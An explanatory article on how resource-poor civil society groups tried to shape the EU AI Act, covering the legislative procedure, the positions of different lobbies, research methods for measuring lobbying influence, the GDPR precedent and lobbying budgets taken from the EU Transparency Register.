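# How civil society groups with few resources shaped the EU AI Act negotiations

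## The AI Act and the groups that tried to change it

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union law that sets common rules for building, selling and using artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, spent the next three years amending it, and the final text appeared in July 2024. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024), a briefing for members of the Parliament, describes it as the first binding law in the world to cover AI across all sectors.

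Many organisations tried to change the Act's wording while it was still a draft. They included technology companies, their trade associations, and governments that wanted to equip their police forces. Civil society groups, which are non-profit organisations that lobby for a public cause, also took part, usually with far less money than the companies.

### What the Act regulates

The duties in the Act depend mostly on what people use AI for. It bans some uses outright, nine by the European Commission's count: harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting that an individual will commit a crime, scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, reading emotions at work or in schools, sorting people by their biometric data to infer protected traits, live facial recognition by police in public places (with exceptions), and apps that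 generate non-consensual sexual images. The last ban came with the "AI omnibus", a 2026 law that also postponed some of the Act's duties.

Most of the text concerns high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet extra requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because it is used in one of eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Article 6(3), the high-risk exemption, lets the developer of a system in one of these areas conclude that the system is not high-risk.

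The duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops the system. It must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, write documentation and make human oversight possible. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties. If a software firm sells a program that sorts CVs, the firm is the provider and the employer who runs it is the deployer. The job applicants are affected people, a group that also includes benefit claimants, migrants and others about whom AI systems make or inform decisions. How much the Act should do for affected people was one of the main disputes in the negotiations.

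The Act demands much less of systems below the high-risk class. Chatbot users must be told that they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. The Act places no duties on other systems, such as spam filters and video games. When it was preparing the proposal, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into this last group, and it repeats the figure in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act.

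General-purpose AI models, which most people called foundation models in the 2023 debates, do not fit this scheme because nobody can say in advance what they will be used for. Such a model is the trained core of a product like ChatGPT, and it becomes an AI system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Providers of these models must meet transparency and copyright rules. Providers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. A model is presumed to be among the most powerful if training it took more than 10^25 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps). *The EU AI Act*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, calls this threshold imperfect but the best available. The AI Office, a unit inside the Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national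 authorities enforce most of the others.

Much of this system comes from product-safety law. The maker checks its product against a set of requirements, puts a CE mark on it and may then sell it anywhere in the EU. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the final text as a hybrid of mostly product safety and some provisions on fundamental rights, chiefly the bans. This design explains much of the argument that followed, because product-safety law deals with makers and inspectors and gives little part to the people a product affects. *Protecting Fundamental Rights in the Age of AI* (Pop) points out that the 2021 proposal gave people harmed by an AI system no means of redress, and civil society groups objected to the whole approach for this kind of reason.

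### From the proposal to the final law

Most EU laws follow the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission drafts a proposal, the Parliament and the Council each examine and amend it, and it becomes law only if both adopt an identical text. For the AI Act, this produced four versions that anyone can compare. The dates below come from European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2024), and the contents of each version from the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a running summary of the legislation.

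| Version | Date | Who adopted it | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 21 April 2021 | The Commission | Four levels of risk; a short list of bans; every system in a listed area counts as high-risk |
| Council's general approach | 6 December 2022 | Ministers of the member states | Narrower definition of AI; a filter on the high-risk class; no application to national security, defence or the military; first provisions on general-purpose AI |
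| Parliament's position | 14 June 2023 | The full Parliament, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions | Many more bans; a "significant risk" test for the high-risk class; a fundamental rights impact assessment; duties for foundation models |
| Final regulation | Provisional deal 9 December 2023; published 12 July 2024 | Parliament (13 March 2024) and Council (21 May 2024) | More bans than in the proposal; separate rules for general-purpose models, stricter for those with systemic risk |

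Lobbying on the AI Act began before the first draft existed. In 2020 the Commission published a white paper on AI and held a public consultation. Corporate Europe Observatory reports in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* that large technology companies pressed officials at this stage to let firms assess their own high-risk systems, and that industry representatives dominated the Commission's expert group on AI. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so its account is partisan. Still, some lobbyists had already helped shape the proposal of April 2021, and a comparison that starts there will miss whatever they had won by then.

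After that the Council and the Parliament worked separately, and they look very different to outsiders. In the Council, a working party of national experts goes through the text first. Ambassadors then take up the politically sensitive points, as the Council of the EU explains in *The ordinary legislative procedure*, and ministers adopt a common position, called the general approach. Very little of this happens in the open. When Denmark sent the working party its comments on the first 29 articles in autumn 2021, the Council circulated the paper (*Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021) under the marking "LIMITE", for a "specific community of recipients". The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, had looked into the Council's practices in 2017 and found maladministration because officials did not systematically record which governments had taken which position. A small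 organisation therefore cannot easily learn which governments are blocking its amendment and need to be persuaded.

The Parliament is easier to follow than the Council because its committees meet in public and it publishes the names of its main negotiators. Two committees led on the AI Act, one for the internal market and consumer protection and one for civil liberties. Each supplied a rapporteur, the member who steers a law through the Parliament: Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian Liberal. The party groups appointed shadow rapporteurs to negotiate on their behalf, including Axel Voss for the centre-right European People's Party, Svenja Hahn for the Liberals, and Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak for the Greens. When Benifei and Tudorache published a draft report in April 2022, the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch could immediately post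 its first assessment, *A Milestone in the AI Act negotiations*, and welcome the new duties on deployers, which no outside group could do with a Council working paper.

The last stage is the trilogue, a series of closed meetings in which the Parliament, Council and Commission work out a common text. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, but the institutions finish most contested laws this way. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) counts 973 meetings between 2019 and 2024. The rapporteur leads the Parliament's team, which includes the shadow rapporteurs. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency speaks for all the governments. The Commission is there to help the other two agree, though some researchers think it often defends its own draft. Staff settle the technical points in separate meetings. All of them work from a four-column document, in which three columns give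 the positions of the three institutions and the fourth gives the current compromise. These columns are in effect the four versions in the table.

The first trilogue on the AI Act took place on the evening of the Parliament's vote in June 2023, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP in *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*. Further rounds followed in July, September and October. Negotiators reached a deal in December after what Gstrein and colleagues describe as a 36-hour marathon, with general-purpose AI among the most controversial subjects.

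Trilogue agreements rarely change afterwards. Members of the Parliament can still propose amendments, but a successful one would reopen the negotiation with the Council, and the EU's General Court noted in 2018 that the co-legislators mostly adopt trilogue agreements "without substantial amendment". The decisive changes therefore happen at the stage outsiders can see least. Corporate Europe Observatory argued in February 2023 that this secrecy favours lobbyists with money and connections, which is plausible but hard to prove because outsiders can see so little of the negotiations. The Ombudsman has repeatedly stressed that access to legislative documents helps citizens only if it comes in time. After an inquiry she opened in October 2023, while the AI Act talks were still under way, she concluded that the Council and the Commission were applying the exceptions to public access too broadly.

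Researchers who study the Act later face the same obstacle. The first three versions are public and dated, so researchers can see whether a phrase from the Parliament's position survived or disappeared in December 2023. But they need leaks and interviews to learn who gave up a phrase and in return for what.

### Who wanted what

Large US technology companies, chiefly Google, Microsoft and Meta, wanted the Act's heavier duties to cover as few of their products as possible. Corporate Europe Observatory, which obtained documents on their lobbying, lists their main requests as self-assessment for high-risk systems, a narrower definition of AI and special treatment for general-purpose AI. It reports that the US government also lobbied late in the negotiations. In early 2023 the Observatory judged that the companies had largely succeeded, since the Council and the Parliament had both postponed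 a decision on general-purpose AI. Four months later, however, the Parliament voted for duties on foundation models.

Trade associations made similar arguments in more general terms, and Madiega collects several of their submissions. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU wanted the law to cover only strictly high-risk applications. The Big Data Value Association complained that the definition of AI would cover even the simplest search and sorting algorithms. The European Enterprises Alliance worried about companies whose general-purpose tools are put to high-risk uses by others. The Centre for Data Innovation, which represents large online platforms, estimated that the proposal would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Economists at the Centre for European Policy Studies, among others, disputed those estimates.

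Smaller European firms and start-ups had somewhat different demands. They could not employ compliance departments as big companies could, so the European Digital SME Alliance warned against overly strict conformity checks and asked for seats in the bodies that write technical standards. It also wanted every member state to run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme for testing new systems before they go on sale. The Council's text met some of small firms' concerns with lower caps on fines and simpler paperwork.

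Governments lobbied over the AI Act and also voted on it. Their shared position was the general approach, which the Council announced in the press release *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022). They wanted to exclude national security, defence and military uses from the law, keep sensitive police data confidential, and state clearly when police may use live facial recognition. The wishes of police forces thus reached the text through governments that were negotiating it. Governments also wanted an AI industry. An article in the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor, *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), described the Council's version as broadly more business-friendly than the Commission's. In the autumn of 2023, France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the states that challenged the Parliament's rights-centred position in the trilogues.

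Civil society groups fell into two camps. The larger was made up of rights groups working on privacy, equality, consumer issues, disability, migration or labour. They included Access Now, Amnesty International, the consumer federation BEUC and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations. More than 120 human rights and civil society groups raised concerns about the 2021 proposal and asked for a ban on indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public places and for limits on AI in border control and predictive policing. BEUC wanted basic obligations of fairness and transparency for AI systems of every risk class, and a right for consumers to seek redress collectively. AlgorithmWatch wanted every operator to assess the impact of its system case by case.

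Safety-focused groups, such as the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and ControlAI, are mainly concerned with severe risks from advanced AI, and they focused on general-purpose models and the companies that train them. In a paper for the trilogues, the Future of Life Institute recommended that the definition of general-purpose AI systems include both foundation models and generative AI, so that neither would escape the rules. After the Council's final vote, the Centre for Future Generations wrote that the Act still lacked a requirement for outside evaluators to test the most advanced models both before development and before release.

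Rights groups and safety-focused groups shared some goals. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, also wanted a ban on automated decision-making in migration, which any rights group could have supported. But lobbyists get a limited number of meetings and lines in an amendment, and the two camps used theirs on different parts of the text. Rights groups cared most about what police forces, employers and welfare offices may do to people with AI, while safety-focused groups cared about what a few developers may release.

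Affected people seldom lobbied in person. Madiega's survey of stakeholder views lists industry associations, research bodies, a consumer federation and several campaign organisations, but no group made up of migrants, benefit claimants or job applicants. The closest to an exception is the European Disability Forum, an organisation of disabled people, which called the agreed text a "partial win on accessibility" in March 2024. Part of the reason must be that many people do not know that AI affects them. Pop doubts that an individual could easily find out that an AI system had contributed to a decision. Professionals in Brussels spoke on affected people's behalf, and it is unclear how well the two groups' priorities matched.

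It is easier to identify which of the groups' demands ended up in the law than to establish whether they would have ended up there anyway. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its general approach. By January the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Gstrein and colleagues regard the Parliament's position of June 2023 as the first draft to take general-purpose AI fully into account. Safety-focused groups that had asked for rules on such models may have persuaded some legislators, but so may ChatGPT's popularity. The influence of rights groups is similarly hard to establish. The Parliament had been calling for AI rules since 2017, and in 2020 and 2021 it passed resolutions asking the Commission for a framework of ethical principles, so some of the members who strengthened the protections in 2023 may have needed no convincing.

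## How to tell influence from access and luck

A group that asked for a rule and later found it in the AI Act can claim that it had access, attained its preference, or had influence, and each claim needs different evidence. It had access if it reached the people writing the law, for instance in a recorded meeting. It attained its preference if the final text came close to what it asked for, whatever the cause. It had influence only if the text would have been different without the group's efforts. Political scientists generally use "influence" in this causal sense, as Dür explains in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008).

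Access is easier to observe than influence or luck, but it is weak evidence of influence. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission?* (2026) reports that, under the current Commission, companies have had 40% of the meetings with Commissioners' offices, trade associations 29% and non-governmental organisations 16%. Those shares show whom officials agreed to meet, but not what they did afterwards. The campaign group Transparency International EU criticises the same imbalance in *New data, more corporate access?* but concedes that access is not the same as an effect on legislation.

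A group can get what it wants by luck, because a government or a stronger organisation wanted the same thing, or because an event such as the release of ChatGPT changed legislators' minds. A researcher who credits the group in such a case overrates its influence. A researcher can also underrate a group that seems to have lost, because it may have stopped its opponents from winning much more, and nobody can see the worse law that it prevented.

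Dür lists several routes to influence besides lobbying meetings. A group can campaign to change public opinion or try to affect who makes the decision, for example which MEP becomes rapporteur. A large company may not need to do anything, because governments that want its investment adjust their positions in advance. If lobbyists shaped a proposal before the Commission published it, they have little reason to lobby afterwards, and a researcher who looks only at the later stage may conclude that they had no effect.

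### Asking, scoring and tracing

Researchers have three main ways of measuring influence. The simplest is to ask people. A survey can ask groups to rate their own influence or that of their rivals, or it can ask outside experts. This method should cover every route to influence, since respondents can consider whatever they know about. But the answers measure reputation. Groups may exaggerate their influence to impress their members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents into organising. Dür notes that on EU trade policy, non-governmental organisations complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the power of non-governmental organisations. Experts may repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful.

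Many of the available accounts of the AI Act negotiations come from participants. Non-profit groups may overstate their influence because they have to show their donors results, and legislators may understate it because they like to say that they made up their own minds.

Scoring preference attainment does not rely on self-reported influence. The researcher works out what each group wanted, usually from its position papers, and compares this with the final law. The method can cover hundreds of groups at once and detects success by any route, including routes that left no record. But by itself it cannot separate influence from luck or show which activity made the difference. It also depends on groups stating honestly what they want, and experienced lobbyists may well ask for more than they expect to get. Most scholars in the field nevertheless settled on this method, and Vannoni (2016) complained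 in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models* that they had done so without properly discussing what it does and does not measure. Matching lobbyists' wording to successive versions of the AI Act is a form of the same method and has the same limits.

In process tracing, the researcher follows a single decision step by step through documents and interviews: what the group wanted, whom it contacted, how those people reacted and what they then wrote. Maria Green Cowles used the method in 1995 to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of large companies, had helped bring about the Single European Act, the treaty that launched the single market. Her evidence was that the group had access to the main decision-makers, its ideas reappeared in their decisions, and the timing fitted. Researchers who know a case this well can also check rival explanations, which surveys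 and scores don't allow.

In process tracing, the chain of evidence nearly always has gaps. A researcher who finds no trace of a conversation may decide that it never took place, a serious risk with trilogues. Interviews fill some of the gaps, but people misremember, and in Brussels the easiest people to interview are often Commission officials with their own view of events. The method also lacks an agreed standard for judging how influential a group was. Dür cites a case study of an oil shipping association that prevented a European fund for oil pollution damage and got decisions moved to the international level, as it had wanted. In the case study, the association still counts as not particularly influential because it affected only technical questions. Dür thought that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential.

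How actively a group lobbies doesn't show how much influence it has. The Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react before it proposes any change to agricultural policy, so farmers can win without much visible effort. Some groups lobby hard for hopeless causes because it attracts members. Dür advises combining the methods because they fail in different ways. A score can show which demands are worth investigating, and process tracing can then test whether the group contributed to the result.

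### What the score is measured from

Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, use a formula that is simple enough to apply by hand:

success = |x − R| − |x − O|

Here x is the position the group wants, O is the outcome, and R is the reversion point, the policy that would apply if the legislators failed to agree on a law. The vertical bars stand for distance, so the score is how far the group would have been from its goal without the law, minus how far it is from its goal with the law. A positive score means that the law left the group better off.

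The result depends heavily on R, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rights group wants a strictness of 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. The Commission proposes 5, and the final law ends at 6. R, the strictness with no law at all, is 0. Measured from R, the group won 6 of a possible 10 points, or 60%. Measured from the proposal instead, it won 1 of a possible 5 points, or 20%.

Both figures are correct, but neither measures influence. If industry would have pulled the law down to 3 without the group's lobbying, the group's influence was 3 points, although it seems to have gained only 1 during the negotiations. If the governments would have settled on 6 anyway, its influence was zero.

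The same method applies to a real case from the study, the Commission's proposal to limit the rolling noise of car tyres. Tyre and car manufacturers wanted no reduction in the existing targets, the same outcome as having no new law, so their position was 0. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all passenger car tyres, and their position was 100. The law set limits between 70 and 74 decibels depending on tyre width, which a Commission official interviewed for the study placed at about 75. The environmental groups therefore scored 100 minus 25, or 75, and the manufacturers scored minus 75.

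The choice of baseline can change which side appears to have won. Across all the issues in the study, with 0 for the least regulation and 100 for the most, the median business group stood at 27, the Commission at 70 and the median citizen group at 100. The median outcome was 50, and the median reversion point (what applies if no law passes) was 0. Measured from the reversion point, citizen groups gained 50 points and business gained 4. Measured from the Commission's position, citizen groups lost 20 points and business gained 20. The calculation is rough, because the medians come from different issues, but it shows how an industry lobbyist and a campaigner can both describe the same law as a defeat. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall 2014) found that assessments of success depend on whether researchers include the reversion point, but how exactly they include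 it makes little difference.

Anyone judging influence on the AI Act should therefore give figures for both baselines, no law and the Commission's April 2021 proposal, and say what each one measures. The no-law baseline shows whether a group is better off because the Act exists, but it credits every supporter of regulation with the Commission's decision to regulate. The proposal baseline shows only what changed after April 2021. Even without the Act, EU data protection law would have restricted some uses of biometric data, and member states might have passed their own AI laws. For general-purpose AI models, the two baselines are nearly the same because the 2021 proposal had no rules for them.

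### Coalitions, information and connections

The best-known large studies of EU lobbying disagree about whether business has an advantage, partly because they measure different things. *Die Macht der Informationen* ("The Power of Information"; Klüver 2012) covers 2,696 interest groups that responded to Commission consultations on 56 legislative proposals between 2000 and 2008. A computer program estimated each group's position from the words in its submission. Klüver counted a group as successful if the official proposal was closer to its position than the Commission's preliminary draft had been. Where a law had passed in time, she also compared the final law with the preliminary draft in the same way.

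Klüver counted all groups on the same side of the preliminary draft as one coalition, whether or not they worked together, and measured the information they supplied by the length of their submissions. Her main finding is that when a coalition's share of all the information rose from 25% to 50%, its members' probability of success rose by about 13 percentage points while the Commission was drafting and by about 10 points during the later negotiations. The length of a group's own submission made no detectable difference. Companies, sector associations and campaign groups were about equally likely to succeed.

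If Klüver is right, a small organisation does best when many others, perhaps including some companies, want the same outcome. However, length is a crude measure of information. A coalition that submits more text usually also has more members, so officials may have responded to its size rather than to the information in its submissions. Money may still matter indirectly, since Klüver found in other research that richer and more professional groups supply more information.

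In nine of the 42 cases that Klüver could follow to the end, the text moved one way before the official proposal and back the other way afterwards, so a group could win the first stage and lose the second. Success was also much rarer in justice and home affairs than in other fields, with odds about 86% lower than in economic policy during drafting and 95% lower during the negotiations. Klüver infers that governments are largely insulated from interest groups when they make these decisions. Only five of the 56 proposals were in this field, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the direction is discouraging for groups that want limits on AI in policing and at borders.

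Logeart (2024), in *Does Access Mean Success?*, tested whether meetings with the Commission help commenters get the changes they want. She compared 482 draft regulations that the Commission had opened to public comment between 2015 and 2023 with their adopted versions, and collected 129,153 comments on the drafts. A comment counted as successful if its wording appeared in the changes or, on a second measure, if the language model GPT-4 classified the changes as meeting its request. She also had the dates of meetings with Commissioners, their staff and senior officials.

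Organisations that get meetings also write longer comments and are more often based in the EU, so a plain comparison would overstate the effect of meetings. Logeart therefore matched comments from organisations with and without meetings that were similar in length, complexity, language, origin and type of author. The comments from organisations with meetings had 22% to 29% higher odds of success. The practical effect is modest, since a comment with a 13% chance of success would rise to about 16%. Organisations that had held one to three meetings got no detectable benefit, while those with nine or more had about 50% higher odds. A single meeting with a Commissioner's office would therefore probably not help a small group much.

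Logeart used the change of Commission in December 2019 to test why access helps. Past meetings with people who stayed on in the new Commission raised the odds of success by about 60%. Past meetings with officials who had left did not help, though they should have if meetings work by teaching lobbyists how the institution operates. Meetings held around the time of the comment, when a lobbyist would be passing on relevant information, had no separate effect. Logeart concludes that political connections matter more than information, but calls the evidence suggestive, which is fair because it rests mainly on one result. *The Enlightened Lobbyist*, by De Bruycker, makes the compatible argument that access and credibility belong largely to individual lobbyists and not only to the organisations that employ them.

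Matching cannot remove every difference between organisations, because some may be better informed in ways that nobody recorded. The study is also limited to regulations that the Commission adopts without a vote of the Parliament or the Council, so it does not cover the AI Act. The findings may apply better to the detailed rules that the Commission can now adopt under the Act.

### When a small organised group beats the public

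The usual explanation of why business wins comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who published it in 1965. Suppose a rule would cost ten companies €10 million each and be worth €2 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain twice what the companies lost. Yet each company has good reason to hire a lobbyist, while no citizen will spend an afternoon on a matter of €2, especially since they would benefit even if somebody else did the work. Ten companies can also easily find one another and share the cost, which 100 million people cannot do. People are even harder to organise when they do not know that AI is affecting them.

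Through their ordinary work, companies also collect technical knowledge that officials need, and governments depend on companies for investment. On this reasoning, business should win most of the time in Brussels.

Dür and colleagues found the reverse. They held 95 interviews with Commission officials about 70 proposals from 2008 to 2010. The officials identified 112 disputed issues and placed 1,043 lobbying actors, 651 of them from business, on a scale for each issue. Compared with having no law, 65% of the citizen groups ended up better off and 12% worse off. Among business actors, 39% ended up better off and 44% worse off. The table gives the average scores, which can range from −100 to 100.

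| Issues | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.8 | 25.2 |
| Lobbyists strongly divided | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Lobbyists less divided | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Parliament and Council legislate jointly | −2.6 | 30.8 |
| Other procedures, mostly with Parliament only consulted | 23.6 | 14.1 |

Dür and colleagues explain their result by the Commission's role in proposing laws. The Commission gains powers by regulating, and it avoids proposals that are likely to fail. Of the 125 proposals it made in 2008, 108 had become law by the time of the study and only eight had lapsed or been withdrawn. A proposal therefore makes some regulation likely, and citizen groups, who usually want more regulation than there is, will probably gain something. Companies often prefer things as they are and can only limit their losses. More than a third of the business actors wanted exactly what would have happened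 without a law, so the best score they could get was zero. The result held when the researchers removed all such cases, and when they adjusted for each group's distance from the Commission's position.

In the United States, by contrast, most lobbying fights end with nothing changing. *Informational Lobbying*, a literature review on an online forum about charitable giving, puts 70% confidence in the claim that money spent against a proposal has more effect than money spent for it, and 80% in the claim that well-resourced groups are generally no more likely to succeed than poorer opponents. A similar pattern may hold within an EU negotiation. The law as a whole will probably pass, but a new clause that only the Parliament wants needs the Council's consent, so its opponents start with an advantage.

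Public conflict seems to help citizen groups. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that business prefers to settle disputes quietly, and that the weaker side gains by drawing more people into the fight. The table fits this idea, since business actors had an average score of 7.7 where no citizen group lobbied. The Parliament matters for a similar reason. Its members need votes, and citizen groups can claim to speak for voters.

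The evidence that publicity affects lobbying success is weaker than the theory. Dür and colleagues counted newspaper reports on each proposal and found no relation between the number of reports and lobbying success; only the division among lobbyists mattered. Klüver found that neither the number of submissions nor the balance between the two sides had an effect. Nearly all the proposals in Dür and colleagues' sample had appeared in at least two of five leading newspapers, so the sample mostly leaves out the quiet technical laws on which business might do best.

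The study has other limits. It starts from the Commission's proposals, and business may already have won its main points by then. The figures come from Commission officials, a kind of source Dür had warned about in 2008. The researchers checked 251 of the officials' placements of groups against the groups' own submissions and found close agreement, but this check did not cover the officials' placements of outcomes. In a later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, the same three researchers reach the milder conclusion that business is no more influential than other interests.

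The AI Act was a prominent and contested law on which the Parliament had an equal say, so these figures suggest that civil society groups would have done fairly well compared with having no law. The figures are much weaker evidence of whether those groups improved on the Commission's proposal.

### The data protection regulation

The closest precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018. It went through the same legislative procedure, and many of the same participants fought over it, with large US technology companies opposing digital rights groups. According to Dür and colleagues, the companies lobbied so heavily in late 2012 and early 2013 that the Parliament received more than 3,000 proposed amendments.

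Privacy activists responded by measuring the lobbying themselves. Their project LobbyPlag compared amendments with lobbyists' papers and found that members of the Parliament had copied text from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce, as well as from privacy groups. *David and Goliath* (Ruohonen, 2019) reports data from a related count of 2,179 amendments, which activists had sorted by whether they strengthened or weakened privacy protection. Members from the left-wing groups, the Social Democrats and the Greens mostly tried to strengthen protection, while members from the other groups mostly tried to weaken it.

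Copied text is unusually good evidence that a legislator received a lobbyist's paper and used it. But she might have written something similar without it, and the party pattern suggests that many members took wording from the side they already agreed with. Amendments are also only proposals, and most of those 3,000 could not have survived because they contradicted one another. A count of copied amendments therefore measures success at an early stage, not in the final law.

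*Shifting battlegrounds* (2026) analyzes every document submitted to two consultations on the GDPR, using records obtained through a freedom of information request. Software that groups documents by topic showed that firms changed their approach between the two phases. They first argued about what the law should include and exclude, then engaged with the more specific interests of other stakeholders. A researcher who read only the later submissions would miss the dispute over the law's scope.

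Ruohonen used the EU's lobbying register to compare the resources of business organisations and civil society groups in 2019. The average business organisation had only slightly more money and staff than the average civil society group. But there were far more business organisations, so their total resources were vastly greater, and they had more ties with one another and with other organisations. On Klüver's account, the totals matter more than the averages because a coalition's members succeed or fail together.

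None of these studies compares the final GDPR with what each side wanted, but a partial comparison is possible. According to Ruohonen, industry argued that self-regulation should be the norm, that people should have to opt out of data collection, and that authorities should never use sanctions. Industry lost on all three. The GDPR is binding, requires consent to be an active choice, and allows heavy fines. The Commission proposed fines of up to 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, the Parliament voted for 5%, and the final law set 4%, so a privacy group that supported the Parliament's figure got two of the three percentage points it wanted added to the proposal. Companies can still process some personal data without consent where they have a "legitimate interest", but this was an existing right from the 1995 law that they defended.

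Privacy groups got much of what they wanted from the GDPR. Their influence is less certain, because in June 2013, between the Commission's proposal and the Parliament's vote, Edward Snowden revealed that US intelligence agencies were collecting data from American technology companies. The scandal may have drawn public attention to privacy rules, as ChatGPT later did to rules on general-purpose AI. The groups had spent years preparing arguments and draft wording, which legislators probably found useful at that point, but someone would have to trace individual clauses to show it.

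The lobbying continued after the GDPR took effect. Ruohonen describes how consultants, law firms and industry groups spread the idea that the GDPR was too complex to work. He thinks this also helped stall its companion law, an update of the EU's rules on the privacy of electronic communications. In 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw that proposal.

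## Comparing budgets, staff and funding

Klüver found that coalitions win or lose together, so it is useful to compare what each side could spend. The main source for this is the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of organisations that lobby its institutions. The Commission and the Parliament set it up in 2011 as a voluntary scheme. *Lobbying in the EU* (2025), a legal review of the system, explains that an agreement of May 2021 made registration mandatory and extended the register to the Council. The agreement came a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act.

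The EU's lobbying register is only partly mandatory. An organisation has to register to get a pass to the Parliament's buildings, for example, but members of the Parliament can still meet lobbyists who have never registered, as Kergueno (2026) notes in *Who really has the EU's ear*. *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), Dataharvest's guide for journalists, warns that the register has no legal force and that its sanctions are weak. Even so, more than 17,000 organisations had registered by spring 2026. Kergueno counts 47% of them as corporate and 27% as non-governmental organisations.

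### Reading an entry

An entry in the EU Transparency Register gives the organisation's purpose, the EU laws it wants to influence, its lobbyists, its finances and the associations it belongs to. Organisations supply nearly all the information themselves, except for the details of Parliament passes and Commission meetings, which come from the institutions' own records. Anyone who thinks an organisation has broken the register's code of conduct can complain, and the register's secretariat can then open an inquiry.

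The official site shows only the current entry, so it is little help in studying a law that negotiators settled in 2023. LobbyFacts, a website that Corporate Europe Observatory runs with the German campaign group LobbyControl, keeps old entries back to February 2012. It copies the official data, including the errors.

Meta's entry for 2023, preserved in LobbyFacts' *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, declared lobbying costs of between €9,000,000 and €9,999,999, because registrants choose a band instead of giving an exact sum. It listed 41 lobbyists: ten working full time on EU lobbying, three at 75% of their time, four at 50%, twelve at 25% and twelve at 10%. Together they amount to 18.45 full-time equivalents (10 + 2.25 + 2 + 3 + 1.2), the unit that makes organisations comparable. Meta left out employees who spent 5% or less of their time on lobbying. Seven people held passes to the Parliament.

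In the same entry, Meta named 14 consultancies and law firms that it had paid during the year, in bands that add up to between about €1.2 million and €1.9 million. It also listed almost 60 associations, think tanks and events that it belonged to or sponsored, including BusinessEurope, DIGITALEUROPE, the American Chamber of Commerce and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Sponsorship does not prove control over what an organisation publishes. The list includes both the Centre for Data Innovation, which produced the €31 billion estimate of the AI Act's cost, and the Centre for European Policy Studies, whose economists disputed it.

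Since 20 September 2021, organisations that say they represent no commercial interest have had to declare their whole budget and main donors in the EU register, but no longer what they spend on lobbying. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) therefore gives a total budget of €1,990,992 for 2023 but no lobbying cost. It lists four people, adding up to two full-time equivalents, and no Parliament passes. The budget isn't comparable with Meta's €9 million, because it covers everything the charity does, including its annual conference, while Meta's figure covers only lobbying. The change took effect five months into the AI Act negotiations, so the register is least useful for comparing the two sides in the years that matter most here. LobbyFacts has asked the EU to make every registrant give an annual lobbying figure again.

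### Technology companies against rights groups

The fairest comparison uses entries from just before the rule changed. The companies' figures come from *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021), a study for Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The rights groups' figures come from LobbyFacts' *Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs (BEUC)* and *European Digital Rights (EDRi)*. The last column is calculated by division.

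| Organisation | Entry | Declared lobbying spend | Full-time equivalents | Spend per full-time lobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | mid-2021 | €5.75m | 5 | €1.15m |
| Facebook (now Meta) | mid-2021 | €5.5m | 14 | about €390,000 |
| Microsoft | mid-2021 | €5.25m | 7.5 | €700,000 |
| BEUC | 2019 | €2.5m to €2.75m | 24.75 | about €101,000 to €111,000 |
| EDRi | 2020 | €0.3m to €0.4m | 5.5 | about €55,000 to €73,000 |

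Google declared 14 to 19 times as much money as EDRi but slightly fewer lobbyists. BEUC, the consumer federation, had almost as many lobbyists as the three companies combined, so staff numbers alone would make it look like the largest organisation.

Much of the explanation is in the last column. EDRi's spending per lobbyist is roughly what it costs to employ someone. Google's is too high for that, so the company must also have spent money on other things, which Meta's entry suggests might be consultants, law firms, association fees and events. BEUC's staff covered food safety, energy, medicines, banking and passenger rights as well as digital policy, so only a few of the 25 can have worked on AI.

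(The old LobbyFacts pages for EDRi and BEUC carry alarming notes that their costs may be "over-declared" and, a few lines earlier, that they are improbably low. The same notes appear on other old entries. They are not findings about either group.)

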